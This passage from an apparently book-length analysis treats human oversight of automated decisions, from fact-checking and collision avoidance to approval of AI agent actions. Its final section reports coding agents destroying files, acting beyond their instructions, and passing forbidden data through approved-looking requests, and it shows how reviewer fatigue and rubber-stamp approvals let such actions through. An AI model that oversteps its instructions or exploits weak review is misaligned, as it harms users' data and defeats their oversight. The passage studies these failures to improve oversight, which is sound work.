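Having people decide everything with the AI's help is slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, because people would overrule many of its correct answers. The best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol still sends about one statement in seven to people, but this improves accuracy by only about 0.4 points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o.

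Those statements are worth sending to people only if the additional correct answers justify the time spent judging them. With GPT-4o, people would have to judge about 20 statements for each additional correct answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to judge about 35, which would take around 26 minutes at 45 seconds each. That might be reasonable for a newspaper checking a serious accusation, but not for a website checking trivia.

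No participant in this experiment worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures depend on people responding to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also depend on people being as good at the cases that are hard for GPT-5.6 Sol as at those that were hard for GPT-4o. This second assumption may be too optimistic, since GPT-4o couldn't search the web and the participants could. If a search by GPT-5.6 Sol leaves a case uncertain, a person's search may also find nothing decisive.

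Errors in the answer key add more uncertainty. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key, and found that the key was wrong or the statement was ambiguous in 12 of them. The model's accuracy may therefore be higher than 86.4%.

In the earlier model of overlapping evidence, the machine should take over the whole task once the AI's precision passes a single threshold. The fact-checking estimates suggest a more gradual change, in which people handle fewer cases and add less to each one as the AI improves.

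### Showing advice only when it helps

When an organisation wants a person to make every decision, the designer can control only what that person sees. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people one of three probabilities worked about as well as showing the exact probability. A display with red, yellow and green lights might therefore be enough, although the experiment used numbers instead of colours.

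Exaggerating an AI's confidence can offset people's tendency to underuse it, but the gain may disappear once they learn what the reports really mean. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of having the AI report 100% whenever its true probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. If people took these reports at face value, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest reports. Once people learned what the reports really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would then only hide information from them.

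Another approach is to withhold advice in cases where it would do more harm than good. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing advice in a given case as

average loss of people who don't see the advice − average loss of people who do

They call this the value of information, but it can be negative because it measures what real people do with the advice. If there is a limit on how often the system can give advice, the best policy is to rank the cases by this value and show advice from the top down until the limit is reached or the value falls to zero.

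Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice, so the researchers used records in which different people had judged the same cases, some with advice and some without. They trained a model on these records to predict both groups' errors.

In one set of records, people identifying fraudulent emails were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they always saw a machine's prediction. Showing the prediction only where the model estimated that it would help, on at most 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. In another set, people identified objects in blurred images. Seeing a short list of possible answers raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and showing the list selectively, on at most 90% of images, raised it to 86%.

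A simpler policy showed advice whenever a separate classifier was unsure of the answer. On the emails, it never did better than showing no advice. Even when a case is hard for a classifier, advice may not help the person deciding it.

Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two experiments with a total of 545 people, who each classified 20 emails or images. The learned policy chose when to show advice to some participants, while others could request it themselves, up to the same limit. Participants did better on the images when the policy chose (80% compared with 77%), but there was no significant difference on the emails (82% compared with 83%).

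Participants were less likely to follow advice they hadn't requested, which may explain the result on emails. *Adherence*, the probability that a person carries out a recommendation, was 96% when they had asked for the email advice and 85% when it appeared automatically. If the system had used the machine's answer every time the policy showed it, accuracy would have been 85%. Choosing the right moment to advise therefore helps little if people ignore the advice. The experiments weren't designed to find out why adherence fell.

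The system could also choose which facts to show instead of giving a recommendation. In the model of *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, showing a person more true facts can worsen their judgement if they don't consider why the algorithm chose those facts. Suppose a third of the plant's units run hot, a third are noisy, and a third are neither. If a unit is neither, telling the operator only that it isn't hot raises the operator's probability that it is noisy from one third to one half. The operator's total squared error across the two features then rises from 0.22 to 0.25.

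An operator who knew that the algorithm always mentions heat or noise when either is present would correctly conclude, when it mentions neither, that the unit is neither hot nor noisy. But finding the best policy for such a reader can be computationally intractable, and that policy can badly mislead someone who takes the facts at face value. The paper therefore recommends designing for readers who don't try to interpret why some facts were selected and others left out.

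The paper tests this approach in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing different features for each home gave the simulated reader a much more accurate picture than always showing the same ones. Showing ten well-chosen features worked even better than showing all 43 features other than the price. The simulation had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether real buyers would interpret the features the way the simulated reader did.

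### Reasons to keep a person in charge

The rule for automating confident cases assumes that the designer can measure what counts as a good decision. In fact-checking, the designer can compare each decision with a known answer. For bail or hiring decisions, the available records may show whether a defendant was arrested again or an employee stayed in the job, but not whether the decision was fair. If a judge departs from a prediction for a good reason that the records don't capture, the curve V counts the departure as a mistake.

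Costs can also change for reasons that are missing from the machine's data. If a hospital depends on the plant's steam today, a needless shutdown might cost more than 70 instead of the usual 10, in which case the operator should keep the plant running even after an alarm. The machine's confidence that there is a fault would not reflect this higher cost.

One response is to send some cases, such as every shutdown that would affect a hospital, to a person regardless of the machine's confidence. This works only for exceptions the designer can anticipate. For the rest, someone who knows the situation must be able to intervene.

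Accountability can also justify human control, even when the machine is more accurate, because people affected by a decision may want someone who can explain it, hear an appeal and take responsibility for a mistake. But responsibility changes how people decide. The operator who feared blame for overruling the alarm obeyed it every time, so the company had someone to hold responsible but didn't benefit from that person's judgement.

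Reserving decisions for people therefore reduces accuracy, and the loss can be estimated. In the fact-checking experiment, forbidding automation lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated drop is larger, from 86.7% to 83.0%. An organisation that values accountability or unmeasured considerations has to decide whether they are worth the additional errors. The loss would be smaller if the people deciding contributed knowledge that the experiment left out.

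### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

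- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so selective automation could comply with it if the overseers can monitor the automated cases and intervene when necessary. Other laws may require a person to decide in particular fields.

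The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces from a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

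Two confirmations protect less than they seem to if the resemblance that misled the machine also misleads both people. Requiring separate verification prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but it can't make their errors independent.

The article warns specifically about relying on AI too much, which it calls automation bias. The fact-checkers relied on the AI too little when it was confident, so a general warning might have made them less accurate. Warnings may not prevent over-reliance either, since telling students to verify an aid's instructions had no effect in Skitka's flight simulation. The duties to help people understand the system and interpret its output could do more good, particularly if providers tell overseers in which cases people tend to improve that output and in which they tend to make it worse.

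These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

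Systems already in use before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

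## How do the answers change when decisions follow one another?

So far, the operator has made one choice per shift, and that choice has not affected the next shift. Real operators can look again ten minutes later, by which time a fault may have become more obvious or done more damage. Their actions now also affect which choices they will have later.

The usual model for a chain of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. Like a one-shot decision, it has states and actions, and each step brings a reward or a loss. It also has *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of moving to each next state after taking a given action in a given state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Many models also *discount* rewards, so a reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay.

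The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the person acts as well as possible from then on. If the process has a last step, one can find the best policy with *dynamic programming*, which starts at that step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a standard example of a machine that passes through eight conditions as it wears out, the last of which is broken. The machine earns 20 per period while it works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair and nothing when broken. The best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. Repairing earns less at first but makes a later breakdown less likely.

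The plant's operator has a harder problem, because they can't see whether there is a fault. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the person's probabilities take the place of the state. An alarm raises the operator's probability of a fault from 2% to 27%, and the policy has to specify what to do at each probability. An action can then be worth taking solely for what the operator will learn from it.

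### Waiting is an action

When the alarm sounds, shutting down has an expected loss of 7.3. Suppose the operator could instead wait a few minutes for a second reading from the same alarm, with errors independent of those in the first.

A second alarm would raise the probability of a fault to 87%, and the operator should shut down. Silence would lower it to 3.7%, just below the 5% threshold, and the operator should keep running. The expected loss under this policy is 5.5, with 0.4 from needless shutdowns and 5.1 from missed faults. The second reading is therefore worth about 1.8.

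But if the fault is real, it does more damage while the operator waits. There is a 27% chance of a fault, so waiting is better only if this extra damage is less than about 6.9.

This calculation assumes that the operator must make a final decision after the second reading. If a third is available, the operator should use it whenever the second is silent, because it would lower the expected loss from 7.1 for running on to 1.2 plus the loss from the extra delay. Since the expected loss after a silent second reading is then much lower, waiting for that reading is worth more from the start.

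| Plan after the first alarm | Expected loss, leaving out delay | Cost of each delay above which shutting down at once is better |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 7.3 | |
| Take a second reading, then decide | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Take a second reading, and a third if the second is silent | 1.2 | 20.6 |

If a loose mounting set off the first alarm, though, it will probably set off the second too. If the second reading always repeated the first, waiting would only give a real fault more time to do damage.

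### The best plan can be poor advice

When a plan has several steps, a person may carry out some and skip others. Suppose a bearing is worn but will last until tonight's scheduled stop. The plant's operators habitually shut down at once for a worn bearing, which costs 10, and never do maintenance during scheduled stops. The software finds a better plan that costs 6: keep running today and replace the bearing tonight. If the operators keep running but don't replace the bearing, it breaks, at a cost of 190.

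An operator who follows each step with a probability of one half has an expected loss of

0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 190 = 54

This is far worse than ignoring the software, which costs 10. The plan is better than the operators' habits only if the operators follow each step with probability above about 98%. Otherwise, the software should recommend an immediate shutdown.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalise this problem. They describe what the person really does as a mixture:

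policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

Here θ is the person's adherence, or how often they follow the advice. One can prove that, for any adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which recommending the ideal policy is worse than leaving people to their habits, by an arbitrarily large margin. The advice can lead people into situations they handle badly on their own. Mixing advice and habit can also work better than following either alone. If the advice is right only at the first step and the habit only at the second, someone who follows the advice half the time will sometimes get both steps right.

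The best advice for a given adherence, meaning how often the person follows the advice, is no harder to compute than an ordinary best policy, because the designer can build the mix of advice and habit into the transition probabilities and rewards. Such advice never does worse than the person's habits, and its results never get worse as adherence rises. When adherence is close enough to 100%, the policy that would be best if always followed is also the best advice. If the designer knows only a range for adherence, it is safest to assume the lowest value in it.

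In this model, adherence affects what to recommend only because decisions affect later ones. If each patient or shift is a separate problem, the best recommendation is the same however often people follow it, although following it less often reduces the benefit.

For the machine that wears out, the loss from recommending the ideal policy depends on the owner's habits. If the owner's habit is never to repair the machine, the ideal policy is still the best advice when adherence is at least 88%. At lower adherence, recommending it can lose up to 13% of the return that better advice would achieve. If the owner's habit is to repair the machine once it has broken, the loss is at most 4%.

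People also have reasons for departing from advice, which can vary with the situation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.8% on average, but raised it for new products on which the tool had little data. A designer who used one average adherence level for all products would miss this difference. The model allows a separate level for each state, provided someone can estimate it.

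Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, propose estimating adherence during use by counting how often the person takes the recommended action. They prove that their algorithm eventually finds the best recommendations if adherence stays constant and the person's habits are known. But when the recommended action is the same as the habitual one, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or the habit.

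Adjusting advice to the people receiving it has worked on a large scale in Alibaba's warehouses. Software there recommends a box size for each order, and workers sometimes choose another. Sun and colleagues (2022; also described by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) changed the recommendation for orders where workers would probably overrule it. Overrides fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Advice only at critical moments

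A machine that advises at every step can be annoying, and much of its advice may be unnecessary. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice. At each step, the machine either recommends an action, which the person takes with a certain probability, or lets the person act out of habit.

Staying silent can be better than giving advice, even if giving advice carries no penalty. In one model, adherence is the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. If a player would make the right move 95% of the time unaided but follows advice only 90% of the time, recommending that move makes it less likely.

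To limit advice further, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the machine's reward each time it gives advice. They prove that the machine then advises only when advising now and following the best policy afterwards would raise the expected total reward by at least the penalty, compared with giving no further advice. The designer can instead cap the number of pieces of advice, for example at three per game.

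The machine also has to learn how often people follow its advice. If it already knows the task and the person's habits, it can begin by assuming complete adherence, advise accordingly, and lower its estimate when people refuse. The number of rounds in which its advice is more than ε short of the best possible is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

H² × S² × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in a round, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The corresponding guarantee for one general-purpose learning method has H³ instead of H², so the difference matters most in long tasks. A second algorithm starts with no knowledge of the task or the person, and needs more rounds. It learns near-optimal advice for every size of penalty at once.

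Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The first part of the course has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third both. With a penalty worth 0.3 stars, the machine gave almost no advice in the first part to a player who chased stars, and little in the second to a player who concentrated on avoiding walls.

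Both players were computer programs with fixed habits, and neither inferred anything from silence. Real people may come to trust the machine's silence, as they trust the silence of an ordinary alarm. The designer would then have to count silence before a mistake as a miss.

### A decision process in the cockpit

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. If another aircraft comes too close, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend", and the pilot has to carry it out.

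Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the older system, TCAS, chooses an advisory. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds. It then picks the direction that gives more separation and, in that direction, the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough.

Pilots don't always respond as TCAS assumes. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended because a controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision by recognising that one crew wasn't complying and telling the other to climb.

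They describe the design of its successor, ACAS X, as a Markov decision process. There may be as many as 10 million states, which include the positions and speeds of both aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the results in a table. This computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. In flight, the system estimates the current state once per second and uses the table to find the action with the lowest expected cost.

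Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, give the costs they used in an early research version:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each time step without an alert | −0.000001 |

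Leaving later costs aside, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.046 for staying silent and 0.055 for telling the pilot to climb, so the system advised the pilot to descend.

This version also allows for slow pilots. Each second, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to, which makes the average delay five seconds. After ten chances, 16% of pilots would still not have responded. The system can't observe the pilot's intentions, so it uses changes in the aircraft's vertical speed to update the probability of each possible response by Bayes' rule.

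Waiting is sometimes the best action here too. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, ACAS X, unlike TCAS, may delay its alert for a moment to see which one ends up higher. An immediate alert might be unnecessary, or might send the pilot in the wrong direction and need reversing.

The designers set the costs by trial and error, not from measurements of how much harm an alert or a reversal does. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that they adjusted the costs over nine rounds, in 15 months, until the system behaved acceptably. The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten in one 21-second encounter. The designers then raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. A policy that is optimal for the wrong costs can still behave badly, and in this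 case people had to see the policy in action to discover that the costs were wrong.

### How ACAS X compares with TCAS

Holland and colleagues tested both systems on the same simulated encounters, using an airspace model based on US radar data. With TCAS, the risk of a near collision was 3.60% of the risk with no system. With ACAS X it was 1.48%, which is 59% lower than with TCAS. ACAS X also caused half as many near collisions as TCAS did.

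In a replay of more than 100,000 real encounters, ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS and 65% fewer reversals. Advisories that required a disruptive climb or descent fell by only 28%. ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest one that seems safe.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers a later version for large aircraft. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air navigation, simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The new system was 16 to 24% safer than TCAS if pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer if one pilot didn't follow them. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

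The gain is larger when the pilot doesn't comply, as one would expect from a system designed around uncertain responses. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pilot model.

TCAS did better in some situations. It was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. TCAS also issued advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. In the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly. EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from these encounters but recommended telling pilots about them in training.

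All these figures come from simulations. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the new system in service. The European Union (2025) adopted a rule that allows large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that airlines don't have to install the new system.

### Trust changes with experience

The penalty ACAS X assigns to each alert is partly a proxy for the alert's effect on pilots' trust. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, in some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. A fixed penalty can reduce the number of such alerts, but it can't represent a pilot who tolerates the first few and then stops responding. To model that change, the designer would have to include the pilot's trust in the state.

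A false alarm could easily cost more by making the operator less responsive to later alarms than it does at the time. At the plant's more sensitive alarm setting, a false alarm costs 2 on average, including the check and the occasional needless shutdown. If it also made the operator one percentage point less likely to answer each alarm over the next 100 shifts, that would add about 3.

In their 2015 studies of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Their later experiments found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

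Distrust can also last because it prevents people from finding out that they were wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision maker learns whether the machine was right only after acting. For example, a doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy may never find out whether the patient had the disease. Even a rational person in this position may never learn how good the machine is.

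Suppose a biopsy costs 10 and finding a tumour is worth 190. A new system flags patients whom the doctor would otherwise send home. If the system is good, 10% of them have a tumour, and if it is bad, none do. A doctor who gives it a 30% chance of being good expects to lose 4.3 on each biopsy, so they would refuse every biopsy and never learn whether the system is good.

But if the system will flag 100 such patients, the doctor should try it. One policy is to biopsy the first ten and continue only if at least one has a tumour. This policy loses 100 if the system is bad and gains 618 on average if it is good, so the expected gain is about 115. It can therefore be worthwhile to follow recommendations that wouldn't be worth following in a single case, because the doctor learns from the results how good the system is. In medicine, this means that early patients undergo a procedure partly for the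 benefit of later ones, which may require the early patients' consent.

### Skills fade without practice

Advice can also change how well people do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so another change at the same time, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain part of the fall.

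Some skills seem to fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks a pilot needs to notice that the automation has gone wrong, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

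In the plant, such a loss could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose relying on the alarm halves the operator's sensitivity to the sound of a worn bearing, from a d′ of 2 to 1, and the operator adjusts both cut-offs to match.

| | Expected loss per shift, skill intact | Expected loss per shift, skill halved |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm working | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Alarm out of order | 1.83 | 3.28 |

While the alarm works, the loss rises by only 0.22 per shift, although the operator now barely improves on the loss of 0.87 that the alarm alone would give. When the alarm is out of order, the loss rises by 1.45.

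A company could preserve the skill by having the operator work without the alarm on some shifts. Each practice shift would add 1.19 to the expected loss. If practising on fewer than about 18% of shifts is enough to preserve the skill, it reduces the overall expected loss even if the alarm never breaks down. Alternatively, the operator could listen to the bearing and record a judgement before seeing the alarm's output, then use both to decide. This adds only the time it takes to listen, but the company would still need to test operators without the alarm occasionally to check that they are keeping the skill.

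## When should a person have to approve an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents ask a person to approve some actions before taking them. The request is in effect a recommendation to approve, so the person can treat it like any other machine advice.

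Suppose the plant uses an agent to adjust its control settings, and 1% of the changes it proposes are harmful. Approving a harmful change causes a loss of 190 and refusing a harmless one causes a loss of 10, so the operator should refuse a change outright only if its chance of harm is above 5%. An operator who knows only the 1% rate should approve the change, with an expected loss of 1.9.

The operator could also examine the change first. If this costs 1 in time and catches 80% of harmful changes, the expected loss falls to 1 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.38. In general, the agent should ask for a review if

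chance of harm × size of harm × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

Here the left side is 0.01 × 190 × 0.8 = 1.52, which is more than 1. If reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, the right side should include that loss. A reviewer who approves everything catches no harmful actions, so asking that person has no benefit, however dangerous the action is.

How the operator should interpret a request for approval depends on which changes the system submits. If it submits every change, a submitted change still has a 1% chance of causing harm. If it submits only changes flagged by a filter as accurate as the plant's alarm, the chance is 15%, so the operator should refuse by default. An examination that finds nothing wrong would lower the chance to 3.5%, which is low enough for the operator to approve the change.

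*Proactive Service Agents* notes that older interactive software used expected utility to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same comparison to a robot that can ask a person what has gone wrong. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With the paper's costs, a robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts alone. The robot should act alone once its accuracy exceeds about 59%.

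### Actions that can't be undone

A harmful action does less harm on average if it can be undone. Suppose the operator notices 95% of harmful changes in time to reverse them, and reversing each one costs 5. The average harm is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 190 = 14.25 instead of 190, and a review is no longer worth its cost of 1.

| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Chance that the operator catches it | Loss avoided by a review |
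|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting that is easy to reset | 1% | 14.25 | 80% | 0.11 |
| Vent a tank | 1% | 190 | 80% | 1.52 |
| Run a script that the operator can barely follow | 1% | 190 | 10% | 0.19 |

Only venting the tank justifies a review. The script is just as dangerous, but it needs a different safeguard, such as a trial run on a copy of the system.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, the harm included some permanent loss in 40%, took substantial work to repair in 29% and was easy to fix in 31%. Serious losses may be overrepresented, since people have more reason to report them.

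Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The user has to approve only sensitive accesses in advance, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual, with fewer prompts to the user. The method doesn't cover actions outside the file system, such as sending an email.

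### When errors spread

The rule above treats each action separately, but an agent may build on its own mistakes. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an agent that misreads a supplier's web page and places forty bad orders before anyone looks. In their model, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, and the average cost per action is

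cost of a review × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread, and β measures how strongly they do. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything when h is above the cost of a review, and nothing when it is below. If β is positive, leaving more actions unreviewed also makes each of them more harmful. The best share of unreviewed actions is then

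a = (cost of a review − h) / (2βh)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs 1, h is 0.3 and β is 1.5. The best share is 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%, so a person should review about one action in five. (The book describes this harm as "a third" of the review cost, but an exact third would give 67%.)

Reviewing the best share of actions helps only slightly in this example. The average loss is 0.73, compared with 0.75 if nobody reviews anything and 1.00 if a person reviews everything. A mixture is best only when h is between 0.25 and 1. Below that range, reviewing nothing gives the lowest loss, although the book suggests that some review is always worthwhile if errors spread.

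Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent. The model also assumes that a review removes all harm and that every action is equally risky. If the designer can tell which actions are riskier, a person should review those instead of a random fifth.

The timing of a review also matters because catching an early mistake can prevent later ones. Yet *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. Waiting until the end is riskier when agents pass work to one another. If each handover preserves 97% of what the person wanted, 14% is lost after five handovers and 26% after ten.

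### Why more requests can mean less protection

Each request also takes some of the operator's attention away from the others. Suppose the plant's agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The filter flags nine of these and about 50 harmless ones. If the operator catches 80% of the harmful changes that are flagged, 2.8 harmful changes get through on average, including the one that the filter missed. Asking about all 1,000 changes would be safer only if the operator still caught more than 72% of the harmful ones.

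*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem with 125 actions by a coding agent. A language model and fixed rules score each action's risk, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

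| Reviews before attention declines | Share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from modelling, not from tests on people. The finding that too many requests do harm follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire. The best shares of actions to review wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, because Turan labelled about two thirds of the 125 actions dangerous. If dangerous actions are rare, far fewer reviews may be enough.

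Because a reviewer's attention is limited, an agent should request approval only when the harm the review would prevent outweighs the effort of reviewing plus the harm the reviewer would miss elsewhere from being more tired. A routine request can fail this test even if it takes only a second to read.

### How often people approve

Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do, for example because it gave a script's name but not its contents. Some reports involved both. These figures don't show how common such behaviour is among users, since most sessions never lead to a public report.

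Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its requests for approval, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing another Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust", but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver.

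How often people approve harmful proposals is a more useful measure of carelessness than their overall approval rate. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because if 1% of proposals are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Turan's assumption that attention declines, although few testers refused even at the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

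If the plant's operator caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, a review would cost 1 but avoid a loss of 0.26. Asking would be justified only if the harm were above about 735, instead of 190.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic has since made the check the default for many users. But in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

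### Fewer requests or clearer ones?

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went too far.

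Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 approval requests on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time.

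So fewer requests didn't make people more careful, although 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to matter. Some approvals may also have been sensible. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed.

Clearer requests may help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoices when the user had allowed it to send only totals. A reviewer who sees only the last step can't know this.

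Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request and asked each to judge 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
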